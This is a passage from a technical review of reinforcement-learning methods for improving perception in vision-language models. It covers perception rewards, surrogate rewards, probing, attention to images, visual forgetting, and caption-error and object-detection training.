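Cho, Park and Park (2026), in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, found a similarly loose connection on real geometry problems. They trained a Qwen2.5-VL model on Geometry3K, with 12 rollouts per problem, and had a larger model judge whether each rollout had identified the necessary facts in the diagram. Across problems, the share of rollouts that read the diagram correctly had a correlation of 0.43 with the share that received a positive advantage under GRPO. This measure compares groups of rollouts rather than single ones and relies on a model as judge, so the match with the puzzle figures is partly a coincidence. Still, the result suggests that the weak signal isn't limited to puzzles.

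### Paying for the transcription

If the reward is too weakly connected to perception, the obvious remedy is to include perception in it. Wu and colleagues used a weighted sum,

$$R = \alpha \cdot \text{perception} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{answer},$$

where each term is 1 if correct and 0 if not. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the usual answer reward, and setting it to 1 rewards only the transcription.

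With $\alpha = 0.5$, the four rollouts on the triangle earn rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These are half the totals in the original example, which used an equally weighted sum, so the advantages are still about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The table below shows the advantages for each value of $\alpha$ that Wu and colleagues tried.

| $\alpha$ | A: read correctly, right answer | B: misread, right answer | C: read correctly, wrong answer | D: misread, wrong answer |
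|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.2 | +1.21 | +0.73 | −0.73 | −1.21 |
| 0.5 | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 0.8 | +1.21 | −0.73 | +0.73 | −1.21 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Above 0.5, the update reinforces both C's accurate reading and its faulty subtraction, because the two share one advantage. This kind of reward therefore has a built-in trade-off between the two skills.

The trade-off appeared in training. Larger values of $\alpha$ generally improved perception and weakened reasoning, although the pattern was noisier than in fine-tuning. For Qwen on graphs, going from 0 to 0.5 raised perception accuracy from 22.6% to 25.4% and lowered reasoning accuracy from 31.0% to 30.0%. End-to-end accuracy rose in three of the four settings:

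| Setting | Before RL | Answer reward only | Best mixture | Change from answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, graphs | 10.2% | 18.8% | 22.4% | +3.6 |
| InternVL, graphs | 15.8% | 20.6% | 22.6% | +2.0 |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 18.4% | 50.6% | 56.6% | +6.0 |
| InternVL, Sudoku | 14.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% | −1.6 |

For InternVL on Sudoku, even the best of the four mixtures did slightly worse than the answer reward alone.

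These differences are small for the size of the experiment. With 500 test puzzles, the difference between two scores near 20% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so either gain on graphs could be chance. Each row also shows the best of four mixtures, which somewhat inflates the gains. Most of the figures come from single runs, because one run took up to 50 hours on four A100 processors. But Wu and colleagues repeated one Sudoku experiment, with $\alpha = 0.8$, five times and got an average of 54.7% with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. If that was the Qwen model, as seems likely from the numbers, the gain over the single run with the answer reward is closer to 4 points than to 6.

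Perception also remained poor in absolute terms. Even with a reward based on the true edge list, Qwen still made a mistake in about three quarters of its graph transcriptions. One reason may be that the reward is all or nothing. A rollout that misses one edge scores the same as one that misses ten, so if none of the rollouts for a graph is perfect, the perception term doesn't favour the more accurate ones.

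### Testing a substitute before using it

Most images come without a true transcription, so Wu and colleagues also tried surrogate perception rewards. They propose testing a surrogate by how well it correlates with true perception on examples where the true transcription is known. Across the values of $\alpha$ they tried, perception improved more after training when the total reward correlated more strongly with perception.

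The comparison covered four surrogate rewards. One uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to score how similar the transcription is to the image. Two are versions of self-reward, in which the model tries to solve the puzzle from its own transcription without seeing the image, either once or four times, and the reward is its success rate. For the teacher reward, Google's Gemini 3 Flash also transcribes the image, and a program compares its transcription with the model's.

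| Correlation with true perception | Qwen, graphs | InternVL, graphs | Qwen, Sudoku | InternVL, Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Self-reward, one attempt | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Self-reward, four attempts | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Teacher | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

CLIP similarity is nearly useless here because it captures the general content of an image, so two graphs that differ by one edge get almost the same score. Self-reward with one attempt is noisy, like the answer reward, because a small model often fails to solve a puzzle that it has transcribed correctly. Averaging four attempts per transcription removes some of that noise but takes more compute. On Sudoku, averaging makes self-reward nearly as good as the teacher. The teacher is less reliable on Sudoku than on graphs, perhaps because it sometimes misreads the handwritten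 digits.

Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on graphs with two of the surrogates, again with $\alpha = 0.5$. With the one-attempt self-reward, whose correlation of 0.32 was slightly below the answer reward's, perception accuracy ended at 21.8% and end-to-end accuracy at 18.4%, both a little below the results with the answer reward alone. The teacher reward raised perception accuracy to 25.0% and end-to-end accuracy to 21.0%, recovering most of the benefit of the true perception reward. These results fit the proposed test, but two surrogates in one setting are not much evidence for it.

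Using the test on ordinary images requires a sample that people have annotated. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) made such a check in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, although they didn't present it as a correlation. Their perception reward is 1 if a text-only model with 14 billion parameters can answer the question from the VLM's description. Three people judged whether each of 979 descriptions contained enough information to work out the answer, and the reward matched the majority judgement in 86% of cases. The published counts imply a correlation of about 0.71, roughly the same as for the four-attempt self-reward on Sudoku. However, the three people didn't judge whether the descriptions were faithful to the images.

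A good correlation at the start of training may also weaken if the model learns to exploit the surrogate's mistakes. Measuring it again during training would show this.

### Ordinary images and larger models

Two puzzles and two models with 2 billion parameters are a narrow basis for a general claim. Real questions rarely need a complete transcription, and the model usually has to decide which facts matter, which the puzzles don't require. It is also unusual that neither model could do these tasks at all before fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues argue that the causes they identified come from the training objectives and so should apply more widely. When they trained on general image questions, with a larger VLM judging the descriptions, the perception reward improved results by at most 1.3 points on the HallusionBench, MMMU-Pro and MathVerse test sets. Dynamic weighting in fine-tuning improved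 results by up to 3.3 points. They had no true transcriptions for these images, so they couldn't confirm that better perception caused the gains.

Misreading is still a serious problem in somewhat larger models. *From Seeing to Thinking* used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on three sets of mathematics problems with images, and Claude attributed 86.9% of them to perception errors.

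Wang and colleagues tested the sum of an answer reward and a perception reward on a 7-billion-parameter model and real images. They also tested a version that adjusts the penalty on the description's tokens when the answer is wrong, reducing it if the description passed the perception check and increasing it if the description failed. This version would reduce the penalty for rollout C's accurate reading and increase it for rollout D's misreading. The table gives the average accuracy over three test sets in each category.

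| Training reward | Fine visual detail | Long documents and slides | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 77.4% | 42.3% | 53.5% |
| Answer plus perception | 80.0% | 43.7% | 53.1% |
| Answer plus perception, with adjusted penalties | 82.6% | 45.5% | 53.3% |

The plain sum produced gains on tasks that depend on perception and a very small loss on reasoning, a mild version of the trade-off seen in the puzzles. Adjusting the penalties roughly doubled the gains. This suggests that part of the problem comes from using one advantage for the whole response, and no choice of $\alpha$ can fix that part.

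Cho and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by using different rewards for different parts of the model, instead of different parts of the response. They wrote short questions about each diagram, such as what length is marked on a given side, and used the model's answers to train only the vision encoder. The projector and the language model learned from the answer reward. The average score over seven test sets rose from 35.2% with ordinary GRPO to 37.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 42.0% to 44.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model. When both signals trained every part of the 3-billion-parameter model, the average fell to 34.0%, below ordinary GRPO. A perception signal can therefore lower scores if it trains the wrong parts of the model, at least in this short run of 16 training steps.

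The asymmetry also appears on a much wider range of questions. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four VLMs on 17 test sets. To find errors that better perception could fix, they gave each model a stronger model's description of the image and counted how many of its wrong answers this corrected. To find errors that better reasoning could fix, they had the stronger model answer from the weaker model's description. Reinforcement learning brought smaller improvements on test sets where better perception could fix more of the errors, and larger ones where reasoning accounted for more of the fixable errors. The method doesn't perfectly separate perception from reasoning, since the stronger model's description may include some of its reasoning.

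Yang and colleagues also trained models with a self-reward for perception and varied its weight, $\alpha$. On PerceptionBench, a set of basic visual questions, this kind of reward raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 24.8% to 29.1%, while GRPO alone reached 25.7%. But increasing $\alpha$ didn't reliably produce larger gains on the test sets with the most perception errors.

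## Game-playing agents and long reasoning: when perception improves or declines

In the experiments so far, a model answered one question about an image and received a score for that answer. Developers also train VLMs as agents, which look at an image, act, receive a new image and often get little reward until the end. In four such games, reinforcement learning made a 3-billion-parameter model better at answering separate questions about the game images, although no reward depended on those answers. In other experiments, however, models trained to reason at length misread images more often than the models they started from, and training on reasoning problems alone weakened at least one visual skill. These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish what the vision encoder represents, what the language model uses, and what the model retains over a long response or a change of task.

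### Four games and their visual questions

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on four games:

- In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of slippery ice without falling into holes.
- In EzPoints, it adds or multiplies the values of two cards to make 12.
- In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck.
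- In Navigation, it searches simulated rooms for an object, using a first-person camera view.

Training used GRPO for 150 steps, with groups of eight attempts at each game. Nearly all the reward came from winning, with small bonuses or penalties for format and invalid moves. The success rate rose from 15.6% to 78.1% in FrozenLake, from 1.6% to 81.3% in EzPoints, and from 13.5% to 80.4% in Sokoban.

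An agent could win more often by choosing better moves, even if it read the images no better. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested perception separately, using questions about still images that require no planning: how many holes a map has, what number is on a circled card in a blurred picture, how many boxes there are, or which of nine objects is straight ahead. Accuracy rose during training in all four games, by up to about 11 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-4B, which they trained only on FrozenLake, improved from 42.2% to 51.9% at counting holes.

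Supervised fine-tuning on 2,400 expert games per environment brought no such improvement, so practice with the same kind of images isn't enough. The games may improve perception for the same reason the coordinate plots did, since an agent that can't see the holes will rarely reach the goal. This is an inference, because no experiment trained an agent without images.

### Probing the encoder and the language model

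Zhang and colleagues used probes to locate the improvement. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a fact, such as the number of holes, from a network's internal activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain the fact in a form that a small classifier can extract. At 11 points during reinforcement learning, they trained probes on the output of the vision encoder and on two of the language model's 36 layers (layer 17, near the middle, and layer 35, at the end).

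| Probe accuracy | FrozenLake | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 65.6–68.9%, no trend | 20.7–23.6%, no trend |
| Layer 17 | 80.6% → 93.3% | 47.9% → 63.6% |
| Layer 35 | 80.6% → 85.6% | 46.4% → 60.7% |

On FrozenLake's 180 test images, the encoder's highest and lowest scores differed by six images, while layer 17 gained 23 by its best checkpoint. In EzPoints, the encoder probe was nearly perfect from the start, so it had little room to improve.

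Layer 17 can beat the encoder, even though all the language model's information about the image comes from the encoder, because a probe measures how easily a small classifier can extract a fact. The language model's layers can combine information from many patches into something close to a count. For the same reason, a flat probe score shows only that the encoder's output became no easier to use for these questions, and the encoder may still have changed.

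Before reinforcement learning, the layer 17 probe predicted the number of holes correctly for 80.6% of images, but the model itself answered correctly for only 28.9%. Even a gain of 11 points would leave the model at about 40%. Part of this gap exists because the probe was trained on 720 labelled images, whereas the model had no practice at this question. Still, the model seems to have had a lot of visual information that it wasn't using.

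In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) found that the training method can affect the encoder. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 1,500 steps with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, then tested the visual features on their own. The features gave 53.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a photo classification test, after GRPO and 52.0% after fine-tuning. Tests of labelling regions of an image showed a similar difference. The comparison doesn't include the starting model, so reinforcement learning may have improved the encoder or fine-tuning may have harmed it. Either explanation would be consistent with the flat probe scores.

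### Adding attention to the image

When a language model generates a token, each of its layers assigns attention weights to the tokens available to it. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much each token contributes. Zhang and colleagues measured relative attention per token (RAPT), which is the average attention on one type of token divided by the average over all tokens, so a value of 1 means that type receives average attention.

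After training, the value for image tokens had risen from 0.3397 to 0.3578, and the value for text tokens had fallen from 2.6979 to 2.6600. If the input contains only these two types, the figures imply that image tokens made up about 72% of it and that their total share of attention rose very slightly, from 24.5% to 25.8%.

To test whether attention affects the answers, Zhang and colleagues changed it directly in the untrained model:

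$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \lambda M\right)V.$$

The fraction contains the usual attention scores, $V$ holds the information each token contributes, and $M$ is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text tokens. Adding $\lambda$ multiplies every image token's weight by $e^\lambda$ before the softmax rescales the weights to sum to one. This increases the total attention on the image without changing the ranking of its parts. They chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation and normally applied it only in the later half of the layers.

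| Tokens given extra attention | FrozenLake | EzPoints | Sokoban | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 82.2% | 25.0% | 78.8% |
| Image, later layers | 33.9% | 83.3% | 27.9% | 80.5% |
| Image, earlier layers | 31.7% | 81.7% | 26.4% | 79.0% |
| Text, later layers | 23.3% | 77.8% | 24.3% | 78.8% |
| Image and text, later layers | 30.6% | 81.7% | 26.4% | 78.9% |

Extra attention to the image in later layers helped in every game, but the gains in the first three were only nine, two and four more correct answers. Some other settings also helped in FrozenLake and Sokoban, so the effect isn't very specific to this one.

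The experiment shows that more attention to the image can improve an untrained model's answers. Reinforcement learning may work through the same mechanism, but this is an inference, and the shifts in attention differ greatly in size. In a second version, Zhang and colleagues learned the bias from labelled visual questions, which raised the image's RAPT in Sokoban from 0.411 to 0.632, a rise about 12 times as large as the 0.018 they reported for reinforcement learning. A small average shift could still matter if it were concentrated in a few important places, but other changes in the language model may explain more of the gain. The intervention improved answers to visual questions, but this doesn't show that it would win more games.

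### Moving layers between models

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, also place the main changes in the language model. They studied three published training recipes based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and compared each recipe's checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning with its checkpoint after reinforcement learning. In all three, the reasoning tokens attended more to the image after reinforcement learning, mainly in the middle and late layers.

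They first worked out what different layers do in the original model. They replaced the image tokens at one layer at a time with those of a second image that differed in one respect, such as the number of objects, and checked whether the answer changed. They also skipped single layers while the model solved text-only mathematics problems. Simple recognition depended mostly on early layers, counting and reading text on early and middle layers, and mathematical reasoning on late layers. They then compared parameters and found that both training stages changed the middle layers most. In the middle and late layers, reinforcement learning concentrated its changes in fewer directions than fine-tuning did.

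Li and colleagues next built hybrid models by copying layers from the reinforcement-learning checkpoint into the fine-tuned one. They used three scores:

- Vision is the share of general image questions that the model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black one.
- Vision-to-reasoning is the share of illustrated mathematics questions that it answers correctly both with the image and with a written description in its place.
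- Reasoning is accuracy on text-only mathematics.

The table shows the change in points relative to the fine-tuned model, first for hybrids with copied middle and late layers, then for the full reinforcement-learning model.

| Recipe | Vision, hybrid / complete | Vision-to-reasoning, hybrid / complete | Reasoning, hybrid / complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | −5 / −5 | +4 / +6 | +3 / 0 |
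| MMR1 | −7 / +6 | +5 / +8 | +1 / +2 |
| ReVisual-R1 | +2 / −5 | +3 / +3 | +4 / +7 |

Copying these layers improved the last two scores in every recipe, so they can produce some of the gains. Other layers can too. In MMR1, copying only the early layers brought larger gains of 10 and 19 points. The vision score rose in some cases and fell in others. A drop is hard to interpret, because a model also loses points when it gets better at guessing without the image.

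Li and colleagues also conclude that the gains require changes in the late layers, but their figures don't support this well. When they repeated reinforcement learning for OpenMMReasoner with the late layers frozen, the reasoning score still rose from 26 to 34, the same as in the ordinary run. The vision-to-reasoning score rose from 21 to 27, compared with 29 in the ordinary run. Freezing the middle layers had a clearer effect on perception, with a vision score of 25 instead of 33.

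### Misreading after more reasoning

In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that eight released reasoning models all did worse on perception questions than the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from. The attention results above, by contrast, might suggest that reinforcement learning makes models attend to images more. On four test sets, the starting model did best, models trained only by reinforcement learning came second, and models given supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning did worst. Supervised fine-tuning therefore probably accounts for some of the decline, but the released models differ in data and training, and Liu and colleagues call their conclusions observational.

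They also varied the length of reasoning within one model. They computed the average difference between the model's activations in long and short responses, then added or subtracted a multiple of it as the model wrote. Accuracy generally rose with length and then fell, and the best length was shorter for perception than for mathematics. Leaving the reasoning empty lowered accuracy on both. This method tests the effect of length better than comparing different models does, although changing the activations may affect more than length.

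In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method. They interrupted three reasoning models at commas, full stops and line breaks, told them time was up and asked for an answer. Early reasoning helped, but the gains levelled off and sometimes reversed. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two test sets that depend heavily on vision, accuracy ended more than 2 points below its peak.

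GPT-5 classified the wrong answers of one of these models, Vision-R1, and attributed 55% to perception, 33% to logic and 12% to missing knowledge. Stopping earlier could have corrected nearly three fifths of the perception errors and about a quarter of the logical ones. These shares are generous, because an error counts as correctable if the model gives the right answer at any earlier stop. Independent guesses among four options at five stops would include at least one right answer 76% of the time. But guessing alone doesn't obviously explain why perception errors were so much easier to correct than logical ones.

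### Does fading attention cause the errors?

Tian and colleagues blame visual forgetting, in which a model relies less on the image as its response grows. In an example from MathVerse, Vision-R1's attention to the image fell to almost nothing. *Remember-R1* (2026) gives an example in which attention to the image stayed higher in the later steps of a correct response than in those of an incorrect response to the same question. These individual illustrations are not enough to establish the explanation.

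Tian and colleagues therefore tested two ways of drawing the model's attention back to the image. One inserted the image again at four places in the reasoning, and the other inserted a sentence such as "I have to look back". Both raised attention to the image and reduced the loss of accuracy late in the reasoning. Reinserting the image improved average accuracy by around 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. This is evidence that looking again helps, but it doesn't show that fading attention caused most of the original errors.

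Low attention can also be harmless if the model has already extracted the visual information it needs. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) tested this by deleting every image token partway through the responses of eight VLMs with 2 to 38 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Image deleted after | WeMath (mathematics) | LogicVista (logic) | MMStar (general) | HallusionBench (misleading images) |
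|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 72.3% | 50.9% | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| 50 tokens | 64.6% | 34.4% | 64.2% | 73.9% |
| 100 tokens | 69.9% | 42.9% | 66.3% | 73.6% |
| 200 tokens | 71.7% | 49.1% | 68.0% | 73.9% |

Deleting the image after 50 tokens of the response lowered scores substantially on mathematics and logic, while deleting it after 200 usually lowered them only slightly. The 32-billion-parameter model was an exception, losing 5.6 points on LogicVista even at 200 tokens. Some of the losses were small because responses that ended before the deletion point were unaffected. On HallusionBench, few responses seem to have been long enough for deletion at 200 tokens to matter.

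The deletion and reinsertion results are compatible. If a model makes little use of the image late in its response, deleting the image at that point will have little effect on its performance, but making the model look again could still help. So the deletion test weakens the argument that falling attention is harmful in itself, but it doesn't rule out that some errors come from failing to check the image again.

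### Rewarding perception late in the response

Tian and colleagues turned their explanation into a training method called vision-anchored policy optimization (VAPO). GPT-5 sees each training image without its question and writes true and false claims about it in equal numbers. After the model has written a rollout, the method picks 20 random positions in it. At each one, it cuts off the rest of the response, adds a claim and asks the model whether the claim is true. The judgment scores 1 if correct and 0 if not, and the perception reward is the weighted average

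$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\,a_k/T},$$

where $s_k$ is the score at position $a_k$ in a response of $T$ tokens. A check at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the beginning. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{acc}}=1]\,R_{\text{perc}}.$$

The last term rewards perception only if the answer is correct. Giving part of a reward only when a condition holds is called gating. Here it is meant to stop the model from getting the perception reward with very short, useless reasoning.

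Gating also changes which groups provide a training signal for perception. Suppose two of four rollouts answer correctly, with perception rewards of 1 and 0.5. Leaving out the format reward, the totals are 1.1, 1.05, 0 and 0, and the advantages of the two correct rollouts are almost equal, about 1.05 and 0.95. If all four are correct and two have the higher perception reward, the advantages are +1 and −1, because GRPO's normalization scales up the small difference in reward. Without the perception reward, that group would provide no training signal. An accurate reading followed by a wrong answer, like rollout C in the triangle example, still gets no credit.

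The 7-billion-parameter model trained with VAPO averaged 51.1% on six mathematics test sets and 63.1% on four general ones. Vision-R1, the best comparable open model in the tests, averaged 49.1% and 59.9%, but it was trained on different data. An ablation gives better evidence, because average accuracy rose as the number of claims increased from zero, which is equivalent to ordinary GRPO, to 20. In the early-stopping test, the VAPO model's accuracy kept rising until the end of its reasoning. The attention comparison again uses one example, so it is uncertain whether better-sustained attention produced the gain. Other methods train attention directly.

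### Skills missing from the training data

Perception can also suffer when the task changes. In the earlier result from Phan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got worse at outlining objects on the LISA test set while improving at mathematics. It had been trained on a collection of reasoning problems without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Its other scores show that only some abilities declined.

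| Training | LISA (outlining objects) | MathVerse | VizWiz (everyday photos) | OCRBench v2 (reading text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.1 | 26.3 | 50.8 | 39.5 |
| Reasoning problems only | 57.6 | 40.7 | 62.5 | 38.6 |
| With general tasks, equal weights | 65.2 | 36.1 | 54.1 | 38.1 |
| With general tasks, adjusted weights (RECAP) | 67.2 | 40.8 | 62.0 | 39.7 |

Training on reasoning alone improved answers about everyday photos by almost 12 points, so it didn't damage every kind of perception. The general tasks that protected outlining reduced the gain in mathematics when the weights were equal. These tasks included finding objects from descriptions, which is closely related to outlining, so part of the protection came from direct practice.

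The full method, RECAP, recovers the gain in mathematics by adjusting the weights during training. For each objective, it divides the average loss over an earlier window by the average over the latest one, adds a measure of how much the loss fluctuates, and gives more weight to objectives with a higher sum. Once the averages have levelled off, an objective with a fluctuation score of 0.3 gets only about 6% more weight than a perfectly stable one. Such a mild adjustment makes RECAP's 4.8-point lead over equal weights on MathVerse a little surprising.

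Training only on reasoning may have made the model see objects less accurately, or it may only have made the model worse at giving the required kind of output. Phan and colleagues' results for released models show how much the form of the output can affect scores. Vision-R1 scored 0.00 on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, where its starting model scored 67.6. Vision-R1 still scored 61.8 on MathVista, so it can hardly have lost all ability to read diagrams, and most likely the test program couldn't find its answers.

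Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause this kind of forgetting. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), models trained on a sequence of multimodal tasks kept their earlier skills much better with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. But Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming the Implicit* that forgetting rose sharply when the tasks differed greatly. Switching from general image tasks to reasoning problems may be a change of that kind.

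### Why the games and the reasoning tests disagree

The visual questions in the game experiments have a number or a name as the answer, and the images come from games the agent has practised. Its training responses were also short, limited to 200 tokens per turn in FrozenLake and 512 in Sokoban. The gains therefore show that the language model got better at using familiar images in short answers. They provide little evidence about whether it would still use an image after several hundred tokens of reasoning, or whether it kept skills that the games don't require.

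Length can't explain every decline. In the long Geometry3K runs, the model got worse at finding named points even though the test questions were short. A more likely reason is that the reward depended only weakly on that skill, whereas winning FrozenLake depends heavily on seeing the holes. None of these experiments ran all the tests on one model, so it isn't known whether an agent that learns to count holes better would also lose track of the image in a long response.

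## Planted caption errors and object boxes: making perception the answer

Reinforcement learning improved perception in the games because an agent that misread the board usually lost. A more direct method is to make the final answer something the model has to see, such as the position of an object, and reward the model for getting it right. A simple rule can then check the answer, and nobody has to score the steps before it. Models trained this way usually get much better at the trained task. The evidence that they also read images better as part of a longer problem is weaker, partly because few experiments separate better perception from other effects of training.

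### One wrong detail in a long caption

A full description of a photograph is hard to grade with a rule, because many different descriptions are correct. *ViCrit* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the model an image and a caption with one planted error, and the model has to find the wrong words. People wrote the original captions, which are detailed and average 196 words. GPT-4 then replaced one phrase in each caption with a plausible but wrong one.

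Suppose a caption of a harbour mentions, among many other details, two gulls on a blue crate, and GPT-4 changes "blue crate" to "blue barrel". The correct answer is "blue barrel", and a program checks it by string matching. The reward is

$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}.$$

The answer may also include neighbouring words, so "on a blue barrel" counts as correct. Taken literally, this rule would give full marks for copying the entire caption. The 7-billion-parameter model can't have relied on copying whole captions, because its score also rose on a test that accepts only the exact words.

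Guessing rarely works when almost any phrase could be the wrong one, so a correct answer is better evidence of accurate perception than a correct choice among four options. But a replaced phrase may clash with the rest of the caption, so the model could find it without using the image, and there was no control model trained without images to rule this out. Wang and colleagues argue that the task requires as much perception as writing a perfect caption. That seems too strong, since the model only has to check what the caption mentions and never has to notice what it leaves out.

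The training set contains 875,000 altered captions. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 72 billion parameters, using a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Average accuracy on eight general test sets rose from 50.6% to 53.0% for the smaller model and from 59.8% to 63.2% for the larger one. The share of the larger model's photograph captions that mentioned absent objects fell from 26.4% to 21.0%.

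Some of the largest gains came on images unlike most of the training data. In a sample of the source images, 59% were ordinary photographs, 10% were documents or charts and 7% were abstract images. The smaller model gained 6.4 points on questions about scientific charts, and the larger one gained 6.5 on MathVerse. Better perception may have transferred to these images, but some of the gain may come from better reasoning, since the comparison is with the untrained models and blind training can also raise MathVerse scores. A run with the same amount of training on ordinary image questions would have helped to separate the effects of perception and reasoning.

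Results on the task itself were uneven. For a separate test, people planted 607 errors of eight kinds.

| Planted error | 7B, before → after | 72B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 23.8% → 46.3% | 36.3% → 48.8% |
| Count | 12.5% → 38.8% | 26.3% → 40.0% |
| Spatial relation | 9.9% → 6.2% | 28.4% → 17.3% |
| Text in the image | 45.6% → 21.5% | 54.4% → 25.3% |
| All eight kinds | 21.9% → 35.6% | 42.4% → 43.0% |

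Wang and colleagues attribute the drops for spatial relations and text to an imbalance in the training data. Extra words in the answers may also have contributed, since the training reward allowed them but the test did not. The larger model barely improved overall at finding planted errors, so it is hard to attribute its 3.4-point gain on other tests to that skill.

### Matching boxes to objects

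Object detection needs no planted errors, because large public datasets already contain objects marked by people. In *Perception-R1: Pioneering Perception Policy with Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models separately on four perception tasks, with 5,000 to 10,000 examples for each. They used Qwen2.5-VL-3B for detection and the older Qwen2-VL-2B for the rest. (Xiao and colleagues' *Perception-R1* is a different project.)

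- To locate one described object, the model gives a box, and the reward is its IoU with the true box.
- To count objects, the model marks a point on each one, and the reward depends on the distances to the true points.
- To read a page, the model transcribes it, and the reward depends on the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn the transcription into the true text.
- To detect all objects, the model lists their boxes and categories, and the reward combines several scores.

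With several objects, the program first has to decide which prediction belongs to which object. Suppose an image shows two dogs. The annotation lists the left one first, but the model lists the right one first, and its boxes have IoUs of 0.8 and 0.7 with the correct dogs. Comparing the lists in order would give both boxes a score of zero. Yu and colleagues instead use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the pairing with the highest total score:

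$$R = \max_{m}\; \frac{s(p_1, t_{m(1)}) + \dots + s(p_N, t_{m(N)})}{N}.$$

Here $m$ is a possible pairing, $p_i$ a prediction, $t_{m(i)}$ the true object paired with it, and $s$ their score, such as IoU. The two dogs now earn 0.75. In detection, replacing this step with comparison in list order lowered average precision (AP) from 31.9 to 23.5. AP is a standard score that falls with both missed objects and false boxes. In counting, the same change made a difference of only about one point.

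Because $N$ is the number of predictions, a model could get a perfect average by marking only the easiest of ten objects. Yu and colleagues added more reward terms for detection and tested them one by one on 10,000 images. The format and IoU terms alone gave an AP of 18.8, and a term for the correct category raised it to 20.2. A term that falls when the model misses objects or marks ones that aren't there brought the largest gain, to 27.6. An extra penalty for misses raised AP to 28.1.

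The best detection model scored 31.9, almost double the untrained model's 16.1. It did better than the older specialized detector YOLOv3 (27.9) but scored well below DETR (42.0). Counting accuracy rose from 60.2% to 78.1%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it slightly to 58.0%.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-RFT++*, use a simpler reward in which the model also states its confidence in each box:

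$$R = R_{\text{IoU}} + R_{\text{conf}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

A box with an IoU below 0.5 counts as a failure and gets an IoU score of zero. The confidence score is $c$ for a successful box and $1-c$ for a failed one, so the model loses less on a bad box if its confidence was low. Both scores are averages over the predicted boxes, so missed objects again don't lower them. With three dogs in the image, two responses might score as follows.

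| Response | IoU score | Confidence score | Total with format |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, IoU 0.9, confidence 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.80 |
| Three boxes, IoUs 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, confidence 0.9 each | 0.73 | 0.90 | 2.63 |

The response that misses two dogs gets the higher reward.

The method still worked well with very little data. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B on eight categories with eight images each, and its mean AP rose from 19.6 to 47.4, compared with 30.2 after supervised fine-tuning. They also trained models on 48 categories and tested them on 17 others. The 2-billion-parameter model improved from 9.6 to 27.9 and the 7-billion-parameter model from 25.0 to 32.3. Supervised fine-tuning reached 16.7 and 26.9. The models had therefore learned something about detection that wasn't specific to the training categories.

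*Visual-RFT++* also rewards steps before the answer when the model uses tools. In one task, the model writes code to repair or crop a damaged image before answering a question about it. Rewarding the model for writing any code at all raised the score from 35.6 to 50.7. Rewarding similarity to a reference program lowered the score to 28.4, below the untrained model's 32.1, probably because it penalized other programs that would have worked.

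### Reasoning before a perceptual answer

Yu and colleagues also compared models that reasoned in words before answering, both in training and in testing, with models that answered directly.

| Task | Untrained | Trained with reasoning | Trained without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating an object (RefCOCO) | 86.8 | 75.1 | 89.1 |
| Reading a page | 94.4 | 77.3 | 95.7 |
| Counting | 60.2 | 74.9 | 78.1 |
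| Detection | 16.1 | 25.7 | 28.1 |

Reasoning lowered the score on every task. On locating and reading, the models trained with reasoning did worse than the untrained ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that these tasks need little verbal reasoning. Liu and colleagues have their models reason first and credit the reasoning with part of the improvement, but they support this with example responses rather than by comparing models with and without reasoning.

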